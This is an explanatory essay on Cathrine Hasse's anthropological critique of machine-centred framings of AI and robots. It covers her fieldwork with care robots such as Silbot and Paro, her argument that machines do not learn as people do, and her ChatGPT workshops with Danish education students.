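# Cathrine Hasse's critique of technology-centric framings of AI and robots

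## Who is Cathrine Hasse, and what does she say debates about AI and robots leave out?

Cathrine Hasse is a Danish anthropologist who studies how people learn, especially when a new technology arrives in their school, hospital or workplace. She is a professor at Aarhus University's Department of Education, where she leads a research programme on future technologies, culture and learning. She argues that debates about AI and robots dwell on what the machines can do and neglect the people around them.

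The terms "practice" and "social robot" recur in her work. Practice means what people do together in a particular place, such as a nursing home or a seminar, with the tools, habits and skills they have there. Social robots are robots that engineers build to interact with people through speech, gesture or touch, often intended for schools, nursing homes and hospitals.

### From a physics institute to ChatGPT

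Hasse's early research was about learning in physics, not robots. According to the biography in STS Infrastructures' *Cathrine Hasse*, she took her doctorate at the University of Copenhagen in 2000 with a thesis on cultural learning processes in physics. For her fieldwork she spent 11 months as a physics student at the city's Niels Bohr Institute. She turned the thesis into a book, *Kultur i bevægelse* ("Culture in Motion"), and Tanggaard's review of the same title lists some of the unwritten rules she learned. A new student did well to cut off a long ponytail and dress discreetly. Good physicists played with physics, in class and in their free time, and teachers rewarded students who toyed with the set problems or even rewrote them. More of the men than the women had played with physics before they arrived, which gave the men a head start. Students who missed the unwritten rules tended to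 feel stupid, and some risked dropping out.

Tanggaard admires the close observation but complains that the reader cannot always tell whether Hasse is describing the students' learning or her own. The two blur because in participant observation, the basic technique of anthropology, the researcher joins in other people's daily life for a long time and uses what she has to learn there as evidence. In *An Anthropology of Learning*, Hasse (2015) gives the example of her first days in a job at a teachers' union. Her new boss handed her a staff directory that supposedly held "everything about the workplace". It covered parking spaces, the reception's opening hours and the company's rules. She made her first mistake the next day, and soon found that she had much to learn that the directory did not mention.

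Her kind of research differs from a benchmark or a survey in the same way. A benchmark measures how well a system performs a fixed set of tasks. A survey records what people say they do or think, under headings the researcher chose beforehand. An anthropologist who spends months in a ward or a classroom can notice things nobody thought to ask about, such as a workaround everyone uses or a colleague whose unnoticed help makes a machine usable. But she sees only one or a few places, so she has to argue for any wider conclusion.

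Hasse began studying robots in Danish nursing homes and rehabilitation centres. From 2011 to 2015 she took part in Technucation, a project on how staff in education and health care understand new technology, and she later coordinated REELER, an EU-funded study of robot development. In *Show me your office*, an Omnibus interview from the REELER years, she says her group's principle is not to write about technology they have not worked with themselves. She published her book *Posthumanist Learning* in 2020. After ChatGPT appeared, she and colleagues at Aarhus studied how master's students used chatbots.

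### What the discussion leaves out

Hasse criticises discussions of AI and robots that start from a machine's capacities and treat people as its future users or as people it will harm. "Technology-centric framing" is a summary label for this approach. She herself writes of robots "as an isolated phenomenon", of technology "viewed in isolation" and of "technology-driven" studies. She argues that such discussions put the machine at the centre and overlook both the people who use it or whose lives it affects and what those people already know.

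Hasse (2017) argues the point about the machine most fully in *Innovation i kulturøkologier* ("Innovation in Cultural Ecologies"), an article on social robots in Danish public services. She begins with Ava, the android in Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, which can pass for a woman in a crowded street. She then turns to Silbot, a large, lumpy, penguin-shaped machine from South Korea that Danish municipalities bought to give older people brain training. She argues that the two are so different that only a shared concept connects them. Media producers give social robots a great deal of attention, she writes, while "very little attention" goes to how they work in practice.

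Hasse argues that the fantasy matters because it helps sell the robots. Companies, universities and governments develop social robots together, often with public money, to try out what is technically possible and sell the result later. Managers of public institutions then buy the robots chiefly to show that they are ready for innovation. Hasse calls a robot used this way a "culture marker", meaning that its value lies mainly in what it signals. A municipal manager who bought welfare technology gave her group a similar account of the Japanese and Korean developers he had worked with, saying that they built devices because they could and seldom went out to look at practical needs.

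Hasse treats Ray Kurzweil, the American computer scientist and futurist, as an extreme example of this way of thinking. Kurzweil's "singularity" is a predicted point at which artificial intelligence surpasses people in ways they cannot grasp. In the 2017 article, Hasse reads it as a story of replacement, in which innovation eventually destroys a weaker, biological humanity. That is a severe reading of a book subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and three years later she attributed a different idea to Kurzweil, that humanness and intelligence can pass from bodies into machines. She also acknowledges in the 2017 article that few robot researchers share the radical vision, so Kurzweil is poor evidence of what most roboticists believe.

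Hasse wrote a position piece about the missing people during the coronavirus pandemic, after watching a run of documentaries about robots and AI from the Copenhagen festival CPH:DOX. Hasse (2020) recalls in *Mennesketeknologi* ("Human Technology") that she counted only one "customer" in *Robolove*, by the Austrian director Maria Arlamovsky. He is a man who takes a doll-like robot on a picnic in a plainly staged scene. Everyone else on screen is an engineer, artist, philosopher or religious figure with thoughts about technology and humanity.

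She found another hidden person in Osaka, at the laboratory of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, who has built a robot double of himself. Hasse herself steered the double with an ordinary game controller, seated in front of three screens, while the system turned her voice into a metallic male one. Robots are usually defined as autonomous, meaning that they sense their surroundings and act on them without outside control. Onlookers in the next room could believe this of the double, which moved its lips and hands and held a normal conversation. Hasse calls it a "wax-doll telephone". She concludes that anthropologists are interested in how such a robot depends on engineers' technical choices, funding, film cameras and the reactions of spectators.

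The same essay qualifies the charge. Over 15 years of fieldwork, including visits to more than 20 laboratories in Europe, the United States and Japan for REELER, Hasse's group met engineers who treated their creations as machines, whether the robots looked like people or boxes on wheels. The engineers hoped for more one day, but that hope did not shape their daily work. Hasse writes that the films show a reality people construct for the public. On this evidence, the distortion arises when someone presents a robot to an audience, rather than in how engineers see their own robots. The presenter may still be an engineer, such as Ishiguro.

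Two years later, Hasse (2022) was harder on the engineers in *Language and Robots*, a commentary on a paper by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. She criticises the "naïve realism found in much engineer work" for overlooking the thinking person who creates the machines as well as "the people using them and affected by them". This is compatible with what she saw in the laboratories, since an engineer can be right that a robot is only a machine and still pay no attention to the nurse who will have to work beside it. But Hasse makes the remark in a concluding paragraph and names no engineering work that commits the error, so it does little to prove her position.

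Hasse gives a more concrete example of neglected knowledge in the robot Silbot. It arrived in Denmark with speech translated directly from Korean, and it scolded people who answered wrongly. Staff at a rehabilitation centre spent a lot of time rewriting its lines, and one of them came to work earlier and earlier to test the system and make coffee for the participants. The robot would have been useless without the staff's sense of how to speak to the people in their care. In the 2017 article, Hasse objects that suppliers sell such robots at high prices although the technology is unfinished and depends on employees to rework it, often without recognition.

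Bruun, Krause-Jensen and Hasse (2025) extend the argument to teaching in *Skrivning, læsning, tekst og refleksiv tænkning med generativ AI på humanistiske videregående uddannelser*. They observe that many studies propose using AI to relieve teachers of routine tasks. They had read none that investigated what teachers spend their time on, which tasks teachers themselves find trivial, or how a task such as marking fits into a student's education as a whole. In their view, proposals to replace teaching with AI therefore underestimate what a teacher's work involves. Their criticism of method is fair, because nobody can say how much of a job a machine could take over without first finding out what the job is, but it leaves open how much of teaching AI could take over.

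### Does the description hold?

Whether researchers really neglect practice is something one can check, and for chatbots in higher education Hasse and her colleagues have checked twice. Hasse, Bruun and Knaap (2025), in *ChatGPT med Relationel Sokratisk Uvidenhed* ("ChatGPT with Relational Socratic Ignorance"), describe a search they made in spring 2023. They wanted studies of how students actually use ChatGPT, with particular attention to the humanities. A study had to go beyond personal reflection, opinion and researchers' reports of their own sessions with the chatbot. Only three rested on empirical, practice-oriented research:

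- Sullivan, Kelly and McLaughlan had analysed news articles and universities' policy responses.
- Firat had put survey questions to 14 doctoral students and seven researchers.
- Jeon and Lee had interviewed teachers about language teaching and had also collected their participants' chatbot logs.

By this description none of the three teams sat with students while they worked, so three is a generous count. Timing explains much of the gap. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and hardly any ethnographer could have observed a class, analysed the notes and got through peer review by the following spring. Hasse and colleagues make this point and expected more such studies to appear. In their news analysis, Sullivan and her co-authors found that public debate centred on academic integrity and new forms of examination. Journalists were writing about students from the start, but mostly about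 what an essay-writing machine might lead them to do, which is close to the framing Hasse objects to.

The larger review, *Store sprogmodeller og AI-chatbots på videregående uddannelser* ("Large Language Models and AI Chatbots in Higher Education") (Bruun, Krause-Jensen and Hasse, 2024), came out in December 2024 and covers research from 2018 to 2024. Hasse says in an Aarhus University interview, *Meet a SHAPE researcher*, that the reviewers screened nearly 14,000 articles. The report includes 141 studies. To qualify, a study had to deal with chatbots or language models as tools for teaching and learning in the humanities or social sciences and, with a few exceptions, be original, peer-reviewed research. The reviewers left out technical subjects, natural science, health science and law, along with purely technical studies and reviews of other research. They list the search terms in a separate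 protocol.

Even after that filtering, they found that most of the research addressed computer scientists' questions. Researchers measured how accurately models answered, surveyed students about their own learning, or compared test scores before and after a trial. Many tested systems they had built themselves. One team measured how willing 60 students were to talk with PETER, its own conversation program for second-language learners. Few researchers studied chatbots in ordinary classrooms or at students' desks.

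This supports the charge, within limits. Bruun and colleagues were looking for the kind of research they do themselves, and they documented a shortage of studies that observe use where it happens. That doesn't show a lack of interest in people, since surveys of students and controlled trials of what they learn are also about people. A review they cite from outside their group, by Memarian and Doleck, offers some support, as it also found few concrete examples of generative AI improving teaching in practice. Bruun and colleagues excluded nursing and medical education, so their figures don't cover those fields. They also stopped screening in spring 2024, and they already assumed that published studies of students' experiences were out of date.

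The charge is harder to sustain against research on robots. Hasse's 2017 article cites a 2014 study in which Chang and Šabanović observed how people in a nursing home interacted with Paro, a robot seal. She argued then that most studies outside Denmark looked at robots introduced by their designers, or came from researchers interested mainly in technical effects. Danish managers bought robots for their own institutions, so she called the country a "goldmine" for anyone who wanted to see how the machines fared. By 2022 she could list a decade of Danish fieldwork on robots in everyday settings.

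The field of human–robot interaction (HRI) has since moved somewhat closer to her position. In *Towards HRI of Everyday Life*, a 2025 collection of eight articles, Zawieska, Obaid and Johal report that researchers increasingly study robots "in the wild", meaning outside the laboratory. They add that developers have often explicitly aimed to place robots in everyday settings, but that nobody has systematically analysed what "everyday life" means. The collection is not wholly independent of Hasse, because Zawieska and one of its coordinators, Jessica Sorenson, wrote a 2019 REELER report with her.

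Its eight studies show how broadly the phrase applies. In one, 28 older adults spent a year helping to draw up guidelines for robots they might want at home. In another, Austrian care workers and residents discussed their work in interviews and card workshops. A third team showed 120 German speakers a short online video of a robot talking in Berlin dialect or in standard German. According to Zawieska and colleagues' summaries, only one of the eight left a robot in people's homes for weeks. In that study, Zafrani and colleagues installed a robot exercise trainer with 19 people aged 75 to 97 for six weeks. The participants divided into "Fans" and "Skeptics", who differed in personal background and in their attitudes to robots before the trainer arrived.

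## Why does Hasse say that machines do not learn as people do?

People come to a new machine with different histories, as Zafrani's Fans and Skeptics did. Hasse argues that people learn by building on what they bring from earlier in their lives, together with other people and the things around them, and that no machine yet learns this way.

### The argument in steps

Hasse starts from the work of the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who described in 1980 how people acquire a skill. Rousse and Scapini (2026) summarise the stages in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*. Novices follow explicit rules about features that anyone can recognise, as when a new nurse works through a checklist of vital signs and medication times. Learners then begin to notice patterns that only experience teaches, such as the sound of an engine under too much strain. Later they choose a plan that determines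 which details matter, and they care more about the outcome. Eventually they see at a glance what kind of situation they face, and experts usually act on this without deliberating. An experienced nurse may notice a change in a patient's breathing or colour and adjust the care before the monitors register anything.

The Dreyfus brothers concluded that computers and robots would never learn like humans. In *Posthuman learning* (2019), Hasse agrees that they had a point and makes two additions, which are premises 2 and 3 below. Her argument then runs as follows:

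1. People begin a skill with rules, but their later learning is uncertain, sensitive to context and intuitive.
2. People build on their preceding learning, meaning whatever they have already learned.
3. From birth, people learn as members of a group, within a culture and with material things.
4. Robots are not social in this basic sense, and their knowledge does not rest on a shared cultural and material world.
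5. An AI that does not learn in this way is not human-like.

Hasse concludes that human-like AI is not possible until robots are "essentially social" and ground what they know in such a world. Premises 4 and 5 are implicit in her summary, but the conclusion does not follow without them.

Hasse criticizes the Dreyfus brothers for saying too little about the social and cultural side of learning. Rousse and Scapini partly agree. They note that the Dreyfus model follows one person's development, and they add the skills people need to coordinate their work with others. Rousse has defended the model in print with Stuart Dreyfus, so this is not a hostile reading.

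In a talk at the University of Edinburgh in June 2016, Hasse gave an example that fits premise 2. According to an attendee's notes on a blog of EDINA, a digital services centre at the university, she said that her time among physicists had changed how she saw the night sky. She used to see stars and constellations, but afterwards she saw thousands of possible suns, perhaps with planets. Hasse and colleagues later described such earlier learning as a potential for learning something new, rather than a store of information to consult.

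Hasse developed these ideas into a general theory in her book *Posthumanist Learning*. She calls people "ultra-social", meaning that they depend on meanings they share with others and have formed through a culture. The theory is "posthumanist" because it does not treat the learner as an isolated mind. It has little to do with the enhanced bodies that futurists such as Kurzweil expect.

### What the word "robot" means to a child

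Hasse explains shared meaning using the work of Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934. In his account, a word is linked to a thought only through the word's meaning, which people form together and keep changing. People also perceive and think with their concepts, so when a word's meaning changes for someone, that person will notice different things. Hasse adds that meaning depends on what people have handled and made, as well as on what they have heard.

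In 2015 and 2016, Hasse and her group tested this in Danish schools. They gave children the same kind of pens and paper and asked them to draw one or more robots doing something, perhaps together with others. Most drew lifelike companions that could talk, dance and watch films, as the children did, and borrowed from *Star Wars* and *Wall-E*. Others drew robots that looked much more like machines. In interviews, the researchers learned that these children had built robots at a special school event, had a brother who built them, or had some similar experience.

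Vygotsky's idea explains why the children's drawings differ. For one child, the meaning of the word "robot" comes from films, while for another it also includes motors and wires. That meaning guides what the child draws, and it may change again when the child builds or encounters another robot. Hasse reports a similar shift among nursing home staff and residents once they had real robots around them.

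These sessions were exploratory, and Hasse does not report how many children drew each kind of robot. Children who already like machines may be more likely to join a robot-building event, so the drawings cannot show that building robots changed the children's ideas. They do illustrate the weaker claim she needs, that the same instruction brings different robots to mind in children with different histories. Drawings from before and after an encounter with a robot would come closer to testing whether the experience changes children's ideas. In an art project called "The Robot Is Present", Aarhus University and a museum collected more than 100 children's drawings, some from before and some from after a visit to an exhibition with the small humanoid robot NAO.

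### How a machine comes to behave differently

Hasse discusses robot learning in *Meaningful Robot Learning*, her chapter in *Learning Under Algorithmic Conditions*, a July 2026 collection edited by de Freitas, Curinga and colleagues. Engineers have found it harder than they expected to combine an agile robot body with learning algorithms. Hasse argues that this has something to do with a lack of meaningful learning, which she defines as "an emotional and engaged correspondence with an environment".

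Hasse begins with William Grey Walter, a British neurophysiologist who in 1949 built small tortoise-like robots that moved around and reacted to their surroundings. Two years later he described a "teachable" version, modelled on Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they got food, and after hearing a bell at enough feedings, they salivated at the bell alone. In Walter's system, pairing a neutral signal with one that already triggered a response made the neutral signal trigger it too. Hasse argues that the bell works on the dog because food means something to it. Walter knew that his robots found no such meaning in their signals.

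Hasse also reports an objection from the American behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who said that Pavlov had assumed the bell meant food to the dog. An observer can see only that the dog salivates. The objection is also a problem for her contrast, because if behaviour cannot prove that a dog finds meaning in a bell, it cannot prove that a machine finds none.

Reinforcement learning, still one of the main methods in robotics, grew out of the same behaviourist tradition. The robot tries out actions, a program scores the results, and an algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. A person has to decide what earns a reward, even though the robot's path isn't set in advance. The children in the drawing sessions had no score to improve, and they worked out for themselves what a robot might do.

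Neural networks store the results of their training as weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one simple unit affects another. Hasse traces this idea to a theory that the connection between two brain cells grows stronger when they fire together. In most current networks, an algorithm compares the output with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A network can learn to recognise pictures of robots this way, but it does so without the experience of having a brother who builds robots or of helping to make one.

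Imitation learning comes closer to how people learn from each other. A person lifts the arm of a robot such as Pepper or NAO, and the robot later repeats the movement without help. Hasse welcomes this work but argues that it does not make the environment more meaningful to the robot. A child who copies an older brother at his workbench can also learn why the brother finds the work worth doing.

Hasse borrows the term "enveloping" from the philosopher Luciano Floridi to explain why robots still do well in some places. Enveloping means adapting the environment to the machine, as people do when they build roads for wheels. Factories, in her words, are "houses built for robots". Robots run into problems when they encounter things that have meaning for people but not for robots.

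In their 2025 article on ChatGPT, Hasse and colleagues apply the same contrast to language models. They warn that "train" and "learn" are anthropomorphisms, words that describe machines as if they were people. In fact, they write, fast mathematical processes open, close and strengthen connections between numbers, and the same procedure applies when a user asks a question. This simplification leaves out a difference that would support their argument. Developers change a model's weights during training, but a standard chatbot answers questions without changing them. It can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation, but the conversation does not change the underlying model, while a student may come away thinking differently.

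Hasse's warning about the word "learning" is a weaker argument, because objecting to the word does not establish how much human and machine learning differ. Computer scientists use "learning" for any improvement a program makes from data, and Hasse herself writes of "robot learning" throughout her chapter.

### Does a different process mean worse results?

Readers could draw three claims from Hasse's argument: that machines learn by a different process, that they must therefore perform worse than people, and that human-like AI is impossible for now. She makes a good case for the first, because none of the methods she describes gives a machine anything like a childhood among other people.

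The account of how people learn is less settled. Rousse and Scapini list several critics of the Dreyfus model, including the expertise researcher Fernand Gobet. He argues that experts recognise large numbers of stored patterns and use them to guide a selective search through possible moves. If he is right, a chess master and a chess program have more in common than the Dreyfus brothers allowed. Rousse and Scapini think the model can be defended against his criticism. Hasse's own additions do not depend on whether Gobet is right, since even on his account a chess master gets the patterns from earlier games and from other players.

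Chess also shows why a different process need not give a worse result. Martin and Williams (2025) reconstruct Hubert Dreyfus's view of the game in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*. He never said that computers could not play good chess, although people often claim he did, but he called the game "uncomputable" because he saw no practical way for a machine to master it. A machine could not search every line of play, since the mathematician Claude Shannon had put the number of possible games at 10<sup>120</sup> or more. Chess also seemed to have no shortcut like the one for nim, a matchstick game that a player can win with simple arithmetic. That left rules of thumb, and Dreyfus believed that experts could never turn their sense of when to break such rules into further rules.

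Martin and Williams argue that he missed another possibility. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of those games came up, the program took account of which move the player had made, how strong the player was and how the game had ended. The grandmasters never had to explain their know-how, because the program could use the record of their play.

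AI systems have since gone much further, and their results in autumn 2026 rule out any general claim that machines must fall short in mathematics. In October, OpenAI (2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The same month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time computers need to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes OpenAI's refutation, which came with a machine-checked proof, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, posted its own refutation and reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for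 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

To find a proof, a mathematician has to pick a promising line of reasoning from far too many to try, and Dreyfus thought this kind of choice took intuition. Explicit rules mainly make it easy to check a finished proof. This weakens a possible defense of Dreyfus, that mathematics is formal and he accepted that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. As recently as 2025, Martin and Williams wrote that deductive logic did not seem to be ChatGPT's strongest suit.

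According to the EDINA notes, Hasse argued in Edinburgh that robots can exchange answers but cannot reason from what they represent, because reasoning takes place among people who hold each other to shared standards. The proofs also count against this claim, because a proof is made of reasons, and mathematicians can hold it to their standards whoever or whatever wrote it. Hasse could reply that a model does not care whether it is right and will not have to defend itself to colleagues, but even if that is true, the proof is no worse for it.

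Evidence from robots supports Hasse more strongly. In November, Google DeepMind (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. Hasse's argument allows for this high success rate because a production line is close to what Floridi means by an enveloped environment. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

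A general-purpose language model can steer a body, which weakens the idea that a machine must have meaningful experience of its surroundings before it can do so. Still, the best model failed in 39 episodes, and a simulation leaves out most of what happens in a real kitchen or hospital ward. The failures also don't show that Hasse has found the cause. A robot may drop a cup because its vision or motor control is poor, and better engineering could fix either problem without making the cup mean anything to the robot.

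### Can a machine draw on what people know together?

Premise 4 fits Walter's tortoises better than it fits ChatGPT. Developers train language models on the writing of vast numbers of people, so the models' answers rest on a shared culture in some sense. Martin and Williams come close to defending this view. They describe Deep Blue's stored games as a sediment of collective human intelligence, and they see today's chatbots as a later version of the same technique. People write and select the texts, a machine finds patterns in them, and people then ask it questions. They argue that this lets computers draw on the unspoken know-how that Dreyfus considered a mark of human intelligence.

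They prefer to treat ChatGPT as one component of an "extended-mind cyborg" rather than call it intelligent. In this partnership, people and machines produce what neither could alone. *Machine learning and human learning* takes a related approach to professions such as medicine and architecture. It starts from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's idea of distributed cognition, in which thinking is spread across people and their tools, and proposes studying professionals and machine-learning systems together.

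Martin and Williams share Hasse's emphasis on the collective, but their argument suggests that a machine can use a group's know-how without having grown up in the group, if that know-how leaves traces in the group's texts and records. Hasse and colleagues grant part of this when they write that people help decide which connections a language model should strengthen. But the model does not take part in the life of the group, as a child does who shows a drawing to the brother who builds robots, hears from him that the thing would fall over, and tries again.

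How much this matters probably depends on the task. Mathematicians write down most of what another mathematician needs to check their work, and the proofs of autumn 2026 show that models trained largely on written material can prove new theorems. Nurses write down much less of what they notice when a patient's colour changes. A model trained on nursing only through text lacks what nurses leave unwritten, unless someone gives it other ways to observe patients.

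### Is human-like AI impossible for now?

The answer depends on what "human-like" means in premise 5. If it means able to do what people can do, AI systems already meet that standard in parts of mathematics, and Hasse's conclusion is too sweeping. If it means learning as people learn, the conclusion is much safer, because no result can refute it. Rousse and Scapini point out that a marathon runner in carbon-plated shoes runs faster without having learned anything. Similarly, a model's proof does not show that it learned mathematics as a student does. But on this reading, Hasse's conclusion no longer predicts what machines will be unable to do.

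Hasse leaves the question open. In Edinburgh she called it virtually impossible to build a machine that reasons as people do, but added that she might be wrong. Her 2019 conclusion holds only "until" robots become social. In *Humanism, Posthumanism, and New Humanism*, a chapter that draws on children's ideas about humanoid robots, Hasse (2022) calls robots an "inverted mirror" that shows people the limits of what they accept as human-like. She also describes being human as a process rather than a fixed state, so in her view the standard for human-like AI can change too.

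Her 2026 chapter leaves the question most open. She writes that algorithms have not yet captured how people learn as they move through a world they care about, and that whether robots could ever learn this way "has yet to be explored". She expects new robots to adapt to their surroundings in ways that blur the line between human and artificial agency. But she does not say what a robot would have to do before an observer could conclude that its surroundings meant something to it, and anyone designing such a test would first have to answer Skinner.

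## What did her studies find when robots and chatbots entered care and teaching?

In Danish nursing homes and rehabilitation centres, Hasse and other researchers watched people get to know robots from South Korea, Japan, Sweden and the United States. The robots came with stories about how smart and autonomous they were and, in some cases, how well they could talk. Hasse reports that staff and residents first understood the robots through these stories and treated them as human-like partners. Over time they came to see the robots as machines that ran on sensors and wires, and many lost interest because the robots could not communicate as people do.

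### From partner to machine

Hasse draws this pattern from about ten years of Danish fieldwork. The studies she lists include doctoral theses and her own article *How Robots Challenge Institutional Practices*. In her 2022 commentary describing the pattern, she does not say how many people the researchers observed or how long their interest lasted, and she claims only that "many, but not all" seem to lose interest. She supports her claim that robot talk comes to feel "empty" partly with a *Wired* review of the social robot Jibo.

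The change was less clear-cut in the sessions with Silbot, a Korean brain-training robot. At a Danish rehabilitation centre, 32 people trained with it in groups of eight. Silbot drove around the room, told them what to do and commented on their efforts while they typed answers on tablets. One participant complained that it was a matter of luck whether its replies were right, and others told it to shut up. An employee told Hasse's group that the participants knew perfectly well it was a machine but still had some connection with it. When Silbot stopped in front of people, blinking and smiling, some blushed and asked why it was looking at them like that. They responded to it as a partner while knowing it was a machine, so one view does not simply replace the other.

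Hasse also met an old woman with dementia who talked to Paro, the robot seal, for a whole night. Ahlin, in a case study of one Paro named Stella, describes a robot the size of a real baby seal that weighs 2.5 kilograms and has white fur and oversized black eyes. It squeaks and moves its head and tail slightly. Paro cannot hold a conversation, so the quality of its replies cannot explain why the woman kept talking.

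Hasse's pattern depends on people learning from one meeting with a robot to the next, which dementia makes harder. *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* describes residents who treated robot animals as living creatures, as objects or as something in between. People with dementia could enjoy an animal they considered fake and be afraid of one they thought was real.

According to Hasse, people kept up longer conversations only with "Wizard of Oz" robots, which a person operates from a distance, much as she did with Ishiguro's double in Osaka. Since people kept talking when a human supplied the words, the robots' mechanical bodies were probably not why interest faded elsewhere.

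### Does "it" become "he" or "she"?

Hasse set out her pattern to disagree with Mark Coeckelbergh, whose 2011 paper *You, robot* argued that the words people use for a robot help shape their relation to it. He wrote that people stop considering the robot a machine and start speaking of it in personal terms, as "he" or "she" instead of "it". Hasse answered that the process goes the other way in her material. She pointed out that he relied on studies by Sherry Turkle and colleagues from 2005 and 2006, when humanoid robots were still new enough to impress people. She also thought he overlooked the small changes in a particular nursing home or ward as people gain experience with a robot.

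In his *Response* (2022), published in the same issue of the journal *Technology and Language*, Coeckelbergh agreed that newer examples would help, that practical experience shapes people's concept of a robot, and that his paper had left out how relations change over time. He suggested studying how people talk about a voice assistant such as Alexa after a few months, when they may have lost interest or found other uses for it.

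But he did not see why the two accounts should go in opposite directions. If people first know robots from stories, as Hasse holds, then language comes first and shapes the experience, as he had argued. He cited experiments by the robot researcher Kate Darling, who gave participants a backstory about a robot and then observed what they did to it. He also allowed that either might come first, since an experience with a robot can give rise to a new story.

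Coeckelbergh's reply answers only part of the objection. Even if language comes first, people can still end up talking about a machine, so the reply does not settle whether they move towards "she" or back to "it". He may be right about the first meetings and Hasse about the months that follow. She admits that people tend to treat the things around them as if they were alive, as he describes. In this exchange, neither of them compares the pronouns people use in the first week with those they use half a year later, which would be a fairly simple way to find out.

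### Do people still lose interest?

The robots in Hasse's studies could barely converse. She attributed the loss of interest to their inability to communicate like humans, and the results with Wizard of Oz robots support her explanation. But machines that can converse are now common, and if she is right, interest should last longer in robots that use language models.

Her finding therefore applies most safely to the robots of the 2010s. To learn whether it holds for newer ones, researchers would have to place a robot that uses a language model among the same residents for many months and record who still talks to it and what they talk about.

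### What staff had to find out

Staff may keep a robot for years if they find a use for it, even if it is poor company. *Studying robots outside the lab* (Blond, 2019) reports a two-year study of the robot Silbot, for which Hasse was one of Blond's supervisors. Blond sat in on training sessions in Aarhus, interviewed people there and in Helsinki, and read project documents. Both cities had tried the robot in 2011 and 2012. The Helsinki team dropped it as unnecessary, underdeveloped and too expensive. Aarhus bought three, and when Blond wrote, older people there, including some with dementia, still attended weekly classes with a later model.

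This use took more than five years to become routine. At first only eight of the 16 games worked. Bright sunlight interfered with the robot's sensors, and the robot drove off its checkered floor into walls and furniture. The developers had built one game around the average height of Koreans, so the motion sensor missed some of the taller Danes' movements. Silbot also made mistakes in Danish, asking players whether they were murdering themselves (*morder*) instead of enjoying themselves (*morer*).

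The instructors worked around these faults. They repeated what the robot said, explained the rules on a blackboard beforehand and let people finish a puzzle after time ran out. When Silbot told the players to buck up, one instructor suggested that it might be tired of playing the same games. The first Danish instructor warned future colleagues that they would have to be pedagogical themselves because the robot was "not pedagogical at all".

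Blond did not track how each participant's interest changed, so the weekly classes do not refute Hasse's pattern. New people could join, and they came to play the games as much as to meet the robot. But the classes do show that an institution may keep a robot long after the novelty has worn off if somebody is willing to do the extra work.

The staff could not fix some of the faults because the Korean developers insisted on making all changes to the system themselves. Hasse (2023) argues in *Socratic ignorance in processes of learning with technology* that engineers and local staff need to work together across institutions when a robot is used far from where it was designed. To do so, they have to acknowledge what they do not know about the technology and about what matters where people will use it. Hasse considers this a precondition for "relational agency", a term associated with the educational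 researcher Anne Edwards for the ability to act together with people from other professions. If the engineers had realised that they did not know how Danes like to be told that an answer is wrong, they could have asked before translating Silbot's lines.

### Asking ChatGPT what education is

Hasse took the idea of Socratic ignorance into teaching after the release of ChatGPT. In May and June 2023, Hasse and colleagues held two day-long workshops at Aarhus University's master's programme in educational anthropology. They analysed the work of eleven participants. Their breakdown gives ten students and one teacher, although they write elsewhere of eleven students and one teacher. The morning's task had four steps:

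1. Everyone had five minutes to answer the question "What is education?" in about five lines, without any aids.
2. One team then spent half an hour with ChatGPT, which at that time ran on the model GPT-3.5. The other team spent it with a three-page text from the field. Everyone wrote a revised answer.
3. The teams swapped, and everyone wrote a final answer of about half a page.
4. The researchers interviewed the participants in groups the same day about how their answers had changed.

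The researchers asked an open question that deliberately did not mention the programme or Denmark, so the participants had to supply the context themselves. In their first answers, seven of the eleven wrote in some way about *dannelse*, the Danish counterpart of the German *Bildung*, which means a person's wider personal, social and cultural formation. Five of them had trained as schoolteachers, and *dannelse* is part of the purpose of Danish public schools.

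None of ChatGPT's first answers mentioned *dannelse*. They defined education as a process in which individuals acquire knowledge and skills and prepare for society and the labour market. Hasse and colleagues think this is probably because the model was trained mainly on English-language texts, but they did not compare models or languages. The participants' own language may also have helped them, since the Danish word for education, *uddannelse*, contains *dannelse*.

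A student whom the researchers call Thulla began by writing that education is broader than becoming wiser, and that it also means developing as a human being and finding new ways to be in the world and relate to others. The researchers recognised this as the idea of *dannelse*, though she did not use the word. In her chat with ChatGPT, she resisted the emphasis on skills and work. She asked in her third prompt what she could do if she did not want to focus on academic learning and growth, and wrote in her fifth that she was not interested in adapting to a changing labour market. Thulla could tell that something was missing because she had an idea of what education was for before she opened the chatbot.

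Lydia, by contrast, opened her final text with a general definition that separated formal from informal teaching, a distinction the researchers traced to her chat history. She had also adopted ChatGPT's smooth, diplomatic tone, writing that education can have many purposes and can vary with country, culture and individual preferences. In the interview, she said that ChatGPT sent her off on tangents and that she needed to practise being very concrete.

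### Knowing what one does not know

Hasse and colleagues explain the difference between the two students with two ideas from Hasse's earlier research on physics students, preceding learning and interpretive frames. People draw on their preceding learning when they ask questions. An interpretive frame is the set of local and often unnoticed standards by which members of a course or profession judge what is relevant. Physics students in Denmark, for instance, learn to attach much more importance to Niels Bohr than those in Italy do. Thulla kept the frame she brought with her, while Lydia came to write within the frame in ChatGPT's answers.

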